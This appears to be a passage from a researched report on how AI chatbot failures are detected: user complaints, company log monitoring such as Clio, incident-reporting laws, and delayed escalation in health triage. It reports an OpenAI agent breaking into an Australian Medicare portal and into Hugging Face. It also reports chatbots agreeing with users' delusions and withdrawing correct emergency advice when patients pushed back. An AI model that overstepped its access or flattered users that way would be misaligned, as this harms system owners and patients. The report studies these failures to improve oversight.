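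A copied complaint may still be true, since someone with a real error on her credit report may use a template because she doesn't know how to phrase a complaint. Companies returned about 469,800 complaints as suspected fraud, but a single credit reporting agency made more than 90% of those returns, and it had an interest in having fewer complaints to answer. The three big agencies also reported giving some form of relief, such as correcting a record, in 2.1 million complaints that year. However, copied complaints violate the assumption that each report is independent. AI tools may make copying harder to detect, since they can easily reword the same complaint many times.

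The bureau has begun to verify people's email addresses and telephone numbers, and it tells them to take a dispute to the credit reporting agency first. Consumer advocates object in NCLC's *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three* that such warnings discourage people with genuine problems. AIR schemes would face the same choice, because identity checks make a campaign more expensive but may also deter someone whose complaint concerns a conversation about an illness or a crime.

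Dai and colleagues acknowledge dangers that include review bombing, in which many people leave hostile reviews as a protest. A minority of users can be enough to manipulate a system that relies on user input. Community Notes, for example, lets X users add corrections to posts and uses other users' ratings to decide which notes to publish. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reports simulations in which coordinated raters suppressed every helpful note of the kind they were targeting once they made up about 20% of raters.

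Statisticians can make the test itself more resistant to fake reports. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (Saha and Ramdas, 2024) describes betting tests that keep their limit on false alarms even if an adversary controls a fixed fraction of the data. In the bank example, a simple way to allow for 10% of reports being fake is to raise the limit on the Spanish speakers' share from 20% to 30%. With the best stake, the alarm would then need about 265 reports instead of 59. The bank would have to choose the 10% allowance in advance, and a larger campaign of fake reports would still trigger a false alarm.

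Checking the reports is a better defence where possible. Shaffer Shane and colleagues, who had to judge screenshots from strangers, suggest contacting the person who posted the screenshot when the stakes justify it. A chatbot company can often look up the conversation instead.

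## Company monitoring and legal duties to report

A chatbot company that can look up one disputed conversation can also search the rest without waiting for complaints. It knows how many people use the chatbot, and it can estimate the failure rate by having doctors or another AI model judge the answers in a random sample of conversations. This estimate doesn't depend on whether users notice a failure, can find the complaint form or are prompted to complain by a news story. On this view, user reports are a poor substitute for records that the company already holds. The approach resembles active surveillance of medical records, except that the company has no record of what happens after the chat.

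### Classifiers and clusters

Large developers already check conversations automatically. Their basic tool is the classifier, a program that decides whether a message or conversation belongs to a category such as fraud or self-harm. Sidhu and colleagues describe fast classifiers that screen messages as they pass between the user and the model, slower and more expensive ones that examine whatever the first set flagged, and other programs that periodically go through the stored logs. But a classifier finds only what it was built to detect. In early 2025, OpenAI was searching its conversations for fraud and foreign influence operations, so it missed the users who were becoming delusional.

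Clustering can find problems that nobody has listed in advance. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of the same name that Anthropic built for this. A language model first summarises each conversation, for instance by stating what the user wanted, and leaves out private details. Software then groups summaries with similar meanings. A model gives each group a title and description, and arranges the groups in a hierarchy that staff can browse. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. A person spending a minute on each would need about ten months of full-time work.

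Clio found abuse that no user would have reported, because the users were committing it. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam, and Anthropic removed the network. Clio also showed that Anthropic's classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and that they wrongly flagged advice on job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

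Clustering is worst at detecting rare failures. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio identifies only patterns that recur across many conversations, so it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. In ordinary studies, it also discards small clusters to protect privacy. Anthropic switches off that safeguard in safety investigations, where a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Even then, a search that finds nothing does not prove the behaviour is absent.

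Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. In the spring of 2026, it let three outside research groups use the tool to study their own questions (Anthropic, 2026). One group, at Stanford, found that people delegated consequential tasks (work that affects others or is hard to undo) in more than half of the conversations it studied. Outsiders could not previously have obtained such a figure, and they need this kind of information to choose a sensible denominator.

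The pilot also showed that a badly worded question can sort conversations into misleading categories. The mistake is hard to catch because the researchers can't read the conversations. They first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats they could read, but some questions that worked well there still gave misleading results on Claude's conversations, which are less casual.

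### Harmful conversations that users like

The best evidence for monitoring comes from conversations that go wrong without displeasing the user. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential". A conversation has this potential if it could leave the user with false beliefs about reality, or if the user hands over moral judgements or important personal decisions to the chatbot. One model discarded irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

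Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude had agreed with users who believed intelligence agencies were persecuting them. About 5% of health and wellness conversations had moderate or severe potential of some kind, though the study did not check whether the medical advice was correct.

These rates are rough, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their results as precise estimates. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. If the model wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe, mistakes would account for 750 of the roughly 1,140 severe cases.

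They then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share of thumbs-up was above average in conversations with moderate or severe potential, and also in those where the user had apparently adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only in conversations with signs that users had acted, or made moral judgements, against their own values. Some of these users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it.

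A thumbs-down therefore works as a warning mainly after the user has discovered the mistake. The Swiss patient called ChatGPT's answer valuable and precise even after his diagnosis, so he would presumably have pressed thumbs-up. A company that checked only low-rated conversations for faults would miss cases like his, and training a model on the ratings, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, might produce more of them. The comparison has limits, since each rating applies to a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a better answer.

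The rated conversations are also a poor guide to trends. The share with moderate or severe potential rose during 2025, especially from about June. Claude may have become worse in this respect, or users may have become more willing to confide in it. Or, as Sharma and colleagues suggest, people may have had fewer basic errors to complain about, so other problems made up more of the feedback. The proportional reporting ratio can rise for the same reason.

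### Faults that users noticed first

When Claude began giving worse answers in August 2025, users noticed before Anthropic did, even though the company had Clio and many other checks. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the decline to three bugs. The first, introduced on August 5, sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. Complaints began early that month, but Anthropic could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback.

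Two more bugs followed on August 25 and 26. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made the first bug much worse. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Complaints jumped on the 29th, but staff did not immediately connect them with the change. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August because the complaints were persistent and increasing, and began to deploy fixes on September 2.

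The company's tests had not captured the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Although the company holds every conversation, its engineers could not freely read the bad ones because privacy controls restrict their access to users' chats, particularly those that nobody has submitted as feedback. A complaint can be useful because it gives an engineer a reason, and often permission, to read the conversation.

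The routing also happened to make the bug easier for users to notice. Once the system had sent someone to the wrong server, it tended to send that person's later messages there too, so a user who received one bad answer often received several. If the errors had been spread evenly across users, each would have had one misrouted message in 125 and might have blamed bad luck.

Anthropic could probably have found the bug sooner if staff had been able to sort the complaints by the server that produced each answer. At first, under 1% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, so even a modest number of complaints about those answers would have been disproportionately high. Anthropic says it had no clear way to connect complaints with its recent changes. It has since developed more sensitive tests, and it promised to run tests continuously on the systems customers use and to build better tools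 for investigating feedback.

A larger study, *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), suggests that monitors often miss faults in generative AI. In Microsoft's internal records from June 2020 to February 2024, people reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, and automatic monitors detected the rest. People reported only 13.7% of the incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services.

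| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| Incidents that monitors detected | 61.7% | 86.3% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |

The "people" in the 38.3% figure include Microsoft's own engineers as well as its customers, so it does not measure user reports alone. Among the serious incidents that the researchers studied closely, about half involved slow or unavailable services, more than a third involved failed deployments, and only 14.5% involved invalid output, including low-quality answers and faulty content filters. But Chen and colleagues note that users often identified and reported incidents involving invalid output. Automated monitoring easily detects a server that has stopped responding, but it records a fluent wrong answer as a success.

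The gap may have narrowed since then, because nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other software. Engineers resolved the incidents that monitors found faster than the ones people reported. The table includes only incidents that people or monitors detected, so it omits those that both missed.

Company monitoring is better than user reports at catching failures when the user is content or is causing the harm. Reports are better at catching failures that nobody has thought to test for, or whose harm appears after the chat has ended. A company can use a cluster of complaints to decide what to look for, then search its logs to find out how often it happens. The public will learn the answer only if the company publishes it or the law requires disclosure.

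### What the law requires

As of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted duties to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. China's rule on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, requires providers to give users a way to report problems and to handle their complaints. Providers must report illegal content to the government, but a complaint about mistaken headache advice would probably stay with the company. The rule does not expressly require anyone to compare complaints.

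The EU's AI Act sets stricter deadlines, but for fewer products. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, the limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is counted from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, which can be when a user complains. The legal category "high-risk" includes software for triaging emergency patients, but generally not a general-purpose chatbot that people ask about their symptoms.

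An amendment to the AI Act that came into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), so Article 73 will probably have little practical effect before then. Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A death after bad medical advice from a chatbot could qualify, because the definition includes harm that a system causes indirectly. But the developer would first have to find out about the death and recognise that its chatbot may have contributed.

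Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that a company has infringed the Act may complain to the national market surveillance authority, which must take complaints into account in its work. But a chatbot can give dangerous advice without its developer having infringed the Act. Article 72 comes closest to a duty to look for patterns. Under it, providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse data on how their products perform. Those data could include complaints, but an ordinary chatbot would again usually not be covered.

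California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires developers of frontier models, the most powerful ones, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or injury
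- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The public can also report such incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. From 2027 it must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, which will bring together reports of these extreme events only. The law calls an incident "catastrophic" only if that single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over a billion dollars of damage, and happens in one of the ways the law lists. Bad medical advice would therefore not appear to fit any of the four kinds of incident, even if it harmed a thousand people one at a time.

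New York's RAISE Act adopted California's definition, so it has the same gap. An earlier version set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. Starting on January 1, 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report, under the terms announced when the governor signed the Act in December 2025.

| Law | What the company must report | Deadline | What happens to a user's complaint about bad health advice |
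|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2023 rule | Illegal content | Not a fixed number of days | The company must accept and handle it |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 2, 10 or 15 days | It may alert the company to a serious incident, if the system is high-risk |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | It falls outside the definition |
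| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours, from January 2027 | It falls outside the definition |

A company that received fifty accounts like the Swiss patient's would probably not have to report anything to a regulator under any of these laws. He recovered, so no single case like his would be serious enough to require a report, and the laws set no threshold for many similar cases. Reporting deadlines also start when a company discovers an incident, which gives it little reason to search its logs for incidents it would then have to disclose.

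### The Medicare portal breach

Some failures involve no user who could report them. On June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another government body, then got into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

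Only OpenAI's logs contained a complete record of what the agent had done. The company's security team had documented the breach by August 12, almost eight weeks after it happened, following a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Four weeks later, on September 10, the company notified the Australian government by emailing Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.

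Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the vulnerability on September 15, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Later that month, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public and said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed, SBS News reported in *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

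Even an excellent public reporting scheme would almost certainly have missed this break-in. In the formula for expected reports, the chance that a user would notice was zero because the agent had no outside user. By contrast, on August 10 ABC News reported the case of the Australian gym member whose agent removed another customer from a waiting list, and ASD (2026), the government's cyber security agency, published a warning based on that story the next day. The government still didn't know about the break-in at its own portal seven weeks earlier.

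The breach is a strong argument for company monitoring, but also for not leaving it entirely to the company, because OpenAI had the evidence all along and took weeks to find it. In another case, an OpenAI agent broke into the technology firm Hugging Face over several days, and the intrusion was visible from outside OpenAI. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI did not notice until well after others had contained the threat and alerted the FBI.

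The new reporting laws might not have made much difference in Australia. OpenAI sent its email at least 29 days after documenting the breach, while California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident. But a break-in that injures nobody and exposes no model weights does not seem to meet California's definition of such an incident, unless the agent also deceived OpenAI to escape its monitoring. The Australian government now plans to introduce its own AI safety legislation in 2027.

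## Delayed escalation in health advice

Delayed escalation is advice to wait, or to seek routine care, when someone needs urgent or emergency care. Testers measure it as under-triage, or rating a case as less urgent than it is. The opposite error, over-triage, sends people to a doctor or a hospital when they could have stayed at home. Unlike the break-in at the Medicare portal, delayed escalation by a chatbot involves a user who could report it, but a seriously ill person told to stay at home may never find out that the advice was wrong.

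Many people consult a chatbot at the point when this error matters. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a survey by KFF, an American health research organisation, in which 41% of those who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

### From a symptom to a report

In a test case described below, a 36-year-old man with asthma is wheezing and has used his rescue inhaler four times without relief. The test classifies this as an emergency. If a chatbot advises him to see a doctor within a day or two, several things have to happen before anyone can learn from his experience.

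User reports can miss cases in which a chatbot wrongly advises someone to delay seeking medical care. For example, a man who is wheezing may be told to wait until morning. He may become too ill to report the advice, and if he dies, his family may not know that he asked a chatbot. If the wheezing eases overnight, he will conclude that the advice was good, although he took a serious risk by following it. If he ends up in hospital, he may blame the pollen, or himself for not going sooner. Even if he does blame the advice, he needs to know where to report it and have the energy to do so, and the conversation must still exist.

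Nobody has measured how many people drop out at each step, so the shares in this table are invented. It starts with 1,000 people whom a chatbot told to wait when they needed emergency care:

| Step | Who drops out | Share who remain | People left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives and is able to report | People who die or are left too ill | 95% | 950 |
| Learns that it was an emergency | People who recover at home, or whose doctor never mentions the delay | 40% | 380 |
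| Connects the delay with the advice | People who blame themselves or still think the advice was sensible | 25% | 95 |
| Knows where to report, and does | People who tell only their family, or nobody | 10% | 9.5 |
| Still has the chat | People who deleted it or used a temporary chat | 80% | 7.6 |

For every 1,000 failures, about eight complete reports arrive, and none comes from the 50 people who fared worst. The Swiss patient with double vision would have dropped out at the third step, because he still admired ChatGPT's answer after his diagnosis.

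A needless alarm is much easier to report than a delay. Someone who goes to hospital with chest pain on a chatbot's advice may learn six hours later that she has strained a muscle. She is alive, knows the diagnosis and remembers the advice. If 90% of such people learn that nothing serious was wrong, 90% of those blame the chatbot, and the last two steps are unchanged, then 1,000 needless alarms produce about 65 complete reports, more than eight times as many as 1,000 delays. A developer who adjusted the chatbot to reduce complaints would make it less cautious, and more people would wait too long to seek care.

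The real difference may be smaller, because many people don't resent caution and others ignore it. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes an American study of a COVID-19 self-assessment tool. Of the patients the tool advised to seek emergency care, 53% had not visited an emergency department within 48 hours, so they had no wasted trip to complain about.

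### Symptom checkers before chatbots

Older symptom checkers asked users fixed questions and then recommended a level of care. The best-known public warnings were about the symptom checker made by Babylon, a British company. From 2017 David Watkins, a hospital cancer specialist, posted examples on Twitter of the app missing possible heart attacks and other emergencies when he entered the symptoms of invented patients. In February 2020 Babylon publicly called him a troll. It said that he had run about 2,400 tests and complained about fewer than 100 of the results, and that its own doctors had confirmed 20 errors.

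Twenty in 2,400 is less than 1%, but Watkins chose the cases himself, so the figure is a poor guide to the rate among ordinary patients. His warnings were useful because he avoided every step at which real cases drop out. His patients could not die, he knew the right answer before he started, and he kept a record of the conversation. Even a low failure rate can matter when these tools are used at scale. Babylon's service in Rwanda delivered nearly 3.9 million AI-supported triage consultations between 2019 and 2023, according to Alamoudi and colleagues.

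Their review looked for studies of AI triage with real patients in primary care and found only four that qualified. Under-triage ranged from 2% to 17.2%, though much of that range may come from different definitions:

- In Finland, a symptom checker rated 151 of 877 patients (17.2%) as less urgent than a nurse did. Only 21 of the 877 assessments met the researchers' definition of unsafe, and when they went through the critical ones individually they found no patient whose safety had suffered.
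- In Canada, researchers counted only missed urgent cases that could have led to harm, and found nine among 581 patients (2%).
- In the Netherlands, an app gave less urgent advice than a telephone nurse in 14 of 126 cases (11%), none of them life-threatening. More than 4,000 other respondents had no such comparison.

Alamoudi and colleagues pooled the three studies and got 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 92%, which is too wide to establish the true figure. None of the four studies tracked harm to patients over time. All the tools followed fixed rules or decision trees, so the results can't be generalized to ChatGPT, which generates a new answer each time and can change it when the user objects.

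### Patients who blame a chatbot

The most detailed public allegations of delayed escalation are in a lawsuit by Scott Winters, a former pastor who had a pulmonary embolism. He sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on July 22, 2026, and accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence (CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026)). The complaint alleges that GPT-4o convinced him that seeking medical attention was unnecessary and might even kill him. Winters says that when he asked about going to the emergency room, ChatGPT told him the staff would run the normal tests and send him home. According to the complaint, one of his doctors rejected the chatbot's explanation that his nervous system was malfunctioning.

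OpenAI replied that treating chatbots as "the whole story" behind people's medical decisions oversimplifies a bigger challenge, according to KYMA's *Florida man sues OpenAI after ChatGPT's guidance lands him in the hospital* (2026). That is a fair point about any single case, though a court, unlike readers of a news story, can examine the full conversation. Winters also wants the court to halt ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's newer health product, until independent evaluators find it safe. His experience is weak evidence for that demand because he was using a different product and an older model.

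Warren Tierney, a 37-year-old father in Ireland, asked ChatGPT about a sore throat. It told him that cancer was unlikely, and he put off seeing a doctor. Months later he learned that he had late-stage oesophageal cancer. The OECD's *ChatGPT's Misleading Medical Advice Delays Cancer Diagnosis*, an entry in its incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, classifies the case as an incident because the advice contributed to the delay. Cancer is unlikely in most people with a sore throat, so the reassurance could have been statistically correct. It would still have been bad advice if ChatGPT failed to add that a persistent sore throat needs an examination. Anyone judging the answer would need to see what Tierney typed and when he typed it.

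People with a sore throat who received the same reassurance and got better had no problem to report. Neither did people whom a chatbot sent to hospital in time, though some may have been grateful enough to tell a newspaper. Finding out how often the advice is wrong therefore requires testing a chatbot on many cases for which the right answer is already known.

### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, describe 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood tests. That made 60 vignettes. Three doctors decided how urgent each one was on a four-level scale:

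- A: care for yourself at home
- B: make an appointment for some time in the next few weeks
- C: be examined within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go straight to an emergency department

The researchers then wrote 16 versions of each vignette, varying the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether the message included a misleading remark, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious. They entered all 960 messages in new conversations over three days and told ChatGPT Health to choose one of the four levels.

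ChatGPT Health under-triaged the emergencies in 33 of 64 answers (52%). The answers came from only four vignettes about two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In every one of them, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It sometimes identified the danger but then discounted it. In one asthma case, it recognised a rising carbon dioxide level as an early sign of poor breathing, but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

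In a supplementary test, all 128 of the chatbot's answers sent patients with a stroke, meningitis, a torn aorta or a severe allergic reaction to the emergency department. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, said in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the chatbot had trouble with more complicated cases, where it misjudged how long a patient could wait. It also erred toward caution, telling 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, though it sent none of them to hospital.

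The misleading remarks had an effect only in borderline cases, where the doctors had accepted two adjacent levels. In those cases, the share of answers that shifted rose from 3.3% without a remark to 13.3% with one. The published odds ratio of 11.7 (95% interval 3.7 to 36.6) comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between vignettes, and does not mean that shifts became 11.7 times as common. Of all 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care. Some of the remarks were false alarms rather than false reassurance, and 30 of the 32 shifts that followed a remark stayed within the range the doctors had accepted. The result is a good reason to investigate what happens when relatives play symptoms down, but it does not show that their remarks caused ChatGPT Health to miss clear emergencies.

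ChatGPT Health behaved most erratically when the subject was suicide. It can display a banner with a crisis line. For a patient who had thought about taking pills, it showed the banner in all 16 answers when the message gave only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the message also included normal blood test results.

### OpenAI's reply and the reruns

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company said it had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and only a limited number of people could use it at the time. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that forcing a single choice may have hidden more careful advice. They also note that real patients leave out symptoms, which would probably make the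 results worse.

Researchers at Macquarie University in Sydney tested the objection. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, put the 60 vignettes to six more recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They left out the variations in race, sex, access and misleading remarks. Sometimes they used the original message, and sometimes they rewrote it in a patient's words without changing the facts. Results on the four emergency vignettes depended heavily on how the model had to answer:

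| What answered, and how | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health, January 2026, all 16 variants | 52% (33 of 64) |
| ChatGPT Health, basic variant only | 25% (1 of 4) |
| Six newer models, original message and answer format | 17% (8 of 48) |
| Six newer models, patient's words, one-letter answer | 21% (10 of 48) |
| Six newer models, patient's words, free answer | 50% |

The answers behind the 50% cast doubt on whether it confirms the original result. The models typically told the patient with suspected ketoacidosis to check glucose and ketones immediately, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or couldn't be taken. Two AI judges often marked this advice as C because they scored only the main recommendation. A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers considered such advice safe, and also doubted that the asthma patient without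 test results had to go to an emergency department at all.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore have a strong case against treating 52% as the rate at which chatbots miss emergencies, but their case for reassurance is weaker. Only one doctor carried out the review, and a patient who reads "today" may wait until after work. They did not test ChatGPT Health itself, and they caution that their comparison can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored. Their earlier experiment with a different asthma case shows that format can have a large effect. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the emergency level in none of 25 attempts when it had to answer with a letter, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could write freely.

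Later models have also done better in some tests, though each test used different cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of questions about breathing problems, found that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged four of 50 high-risk cases, compared with eight for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. *ELICITED* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less likely than a number of open-weight models to underestimate urgency by several levels. The January figure covers one product over three days and should not be used to describe chatbots in general, or even ChatGPT Health today.

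Newer models may also be better at signalling doubt, which would help a company choose conversations to check. In *ELICITED*, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 expressed lower confidence when they made severe under-triage errors. By contrast, in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence as high in all 23 cases where they missed an emergency.

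### When the patient talks the chatbot round

A single-message test can't show whether a chatbot keeps to good advice after the patient objects. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) examined this with three WhatsApp health chatbots that served people in South Africa, Kenya and India. An AI model simulated the patients for up to ten turns and often played down a symptom without adding any new medical fact.

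Several times, the chatbot recognised an emergency and then backed down. One simulated woman in Kenya was 32 weeks pregnant, and her baby had moved less than usual for a whole day. When the chatbot warned her, she said that she had felt a couple of small movements and that babies sleep a lot. The chatbot agreed that this could be normal. The Kenyan chatbot initially held to its warning in only two of nine such scenarios, but it did so in all nine after the developers changed its instructions and the surrounding software.

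Changing the instructions did not fix every failure, because some came from software outside the model. In one conversation, the chatbot raised a concern about high blood pressure after childbirth. The user thanked it, and the software treated the thanks as a goodbye and ended the session. Someone reading only the transcript could easily blame the model and try to fix it instead of the software.

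The same AI model simulated the patients and judged the conversations. UserTrace, the company that developed the test, also has an interest in showing that such tests are necessary. But *PatientAgentBench* (2026) found the same pattern. The weakest health agents it tested sometimes downgraded a correct recommendation when the patient pushed back, and Winters alleges a similar downgrade.

Mittal and colleagues argue that user feedback is unlikely to reveal delayed escalation, because a woman who has persuaded herself that her bleeding isn't serious will find it helpful when the chatbot agrees.

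### What records of real use have found

A German chatbot called jAImes answers questions about Parkinson's disease. Lange, Mardi and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease*, checked all 2,035 conversations from the chatbot's first 129 days of public use, through March 20, 2026. A separate AI model flagged 212 of them, and the team added 12 more that had negative or mixed user ratings. After a first human review, specialists examined 45 conversations and confirmed five critical failures.

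Three of the five cases involved explicit suicidal thoughts. In two of these, the chatbot gave emergency contacts but did not follow its crisis instructions properly. In the third, a user wrote about suicide shortly after a Parkinson's diagnosis, and the chatbot offered no crisis contacts or direct support. The chatbot's developer had given it specific instructions for responding to suicidal users, and clinicians had tested it informally for about six months before launch.

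User ratings would have been a poor way to find these failures. Of the 267 conversations that users rated, only 28 received a negative rating. Lange and colleagues mention a negative rating for just one of the five critical conversations, one involving wrong information about a clinical trial. People in despair may not be thinking about the quality of the service.

The log review had serious limits too. It began after the 129 days were over, and the service was anonymous, so nobody could check on the person who had written about suicide. The operators changed the crisis instructions, and the chatbot now responds to the same conversation as intended. Neurologists also reread 100 randomly chosen conversations that the screening model had rated as good and found critical mistakes in four, all about medicines. At that rate, about 72 of the 1,803 conversations rated as good would contain such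 a mistake, with a plausible range of 29 to 177. The people who developed and commissioned jAImes took part in the study, though independent specialists decided which failures were critical.

*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies and found little systematic monitoring for harm, even though some of the chatbots had missed suicidal thoughts.

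Hospitals can start with patients who have come to harm and check their records for chatbot use. Olsen and colleagues (2026) searched Danish psychiatric notes from September 2022 to June 2025 for descriptions of chatbot use. According to Reiter's *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, they found 38 cases of harm, such as chatbots reinforcing delusions or mania. That was less than 0.1% of the patients who used the service. The true number could be much higher, because a case appears in the notes only if the patient mentioned a chatbot and the clinician wrote it down. Some of the 38 patients might have become just as ill without a chatbot. The harms Reiter mentions concern worsening illness more than late treatment, but the same method would work for strokes or asthma attacks if emergency staff routinely asked about chatbots.

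### A report form for late care

A general complaint box collects remarks such as "ChatGPT nearly killed my husband", which may be true but give an investigator little to work with. A form for delayed escalation needs to establish what the chatbot said, what happened afterwards, and whether the one led to the other:

| Item | What the reporter provides | Why investigators need it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice given | The chatbot's words about when and where to get care, including any warning that it later withdrew | Separates "wait until Monday" from "go today, or now if it gets worse" |
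| Symptoms | What the user typed, and anything important that they left out | Shows whether the chatbot ignored a warning sign or failed to ask about it |
| Time to care | When the symptoms began, when the chat took place and when the patient first saw a clinician | Gives the length of the delay |
| Earlier plans | What the user intended to do before asking, and what other people advised | Helps to judge whether the chatbot changed the decision |
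| Final diagnosis | The diagnosis, who made it and whether the delay affected the outcome | Confirms that there was an emergency |
| Model version | Product, model name if visible, date, time and device | Lets the company find the exact version and any recent change |
| Transcript | A link to the whole conversation, and permission to inspect the company's logs | Allows others to check the account and find faults outside the model |
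| Follow-up | Contact details, if the reporter is willing, and consent to a call a month later | Captures diagnoses and complications that emerge later |

Most of these items should be optional, because a long form would discourage people who are still ill. A relative or a doctor should also be able to fill in the form. Doctors are especially valuable because they know the diagnosis and can report for patients who have died or who, like the Swiss patient, see nothing wrong with the advice.

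Several doctors who don't know the outcome should first judge from the transcript alone how urgently the person needed care, given what the chatbot knew or could have found out by asking. If they knew the outcome, hindsight would make almost any reassurance look reckless. Mixing in ordinary conversations that ended well would help keep them from assuming that every case ended badly. More than one doctor is needed because doctors disagree. In a set of 15 difficult answers from the Sydney study, the reviewing doctor's own choice fell within the original study's accepted range only six times.

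Analysts would then group the confirmed failures by the mistake the chatbot made, since grouping by disease could split one fault among many diagnoses. Suppose a company confirms 14 reports in three months. They concern asthma, bleeding in pregnancy, chest pain and an infected foot, but in nine of them the chatbot urged emergency care and then withdrew the advice when the user said things were improving. The company replays each of the nine conversations 20 times on the current model, which withdraws the advice in 63 of the 180 attempts. The company then searches its logs and finds 50,000 conversations in which the chatbot recommended emergency care. In 2,000 of them, or 4%, the chatbot later softened the recommendation although the user had given no new information.

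These numbers are invented, but the order of the steps matters. The company could also compare versions with the two-by-two table used for drug reports, as long as it kept in mind that the other complaints may be mostly about needless alarms.

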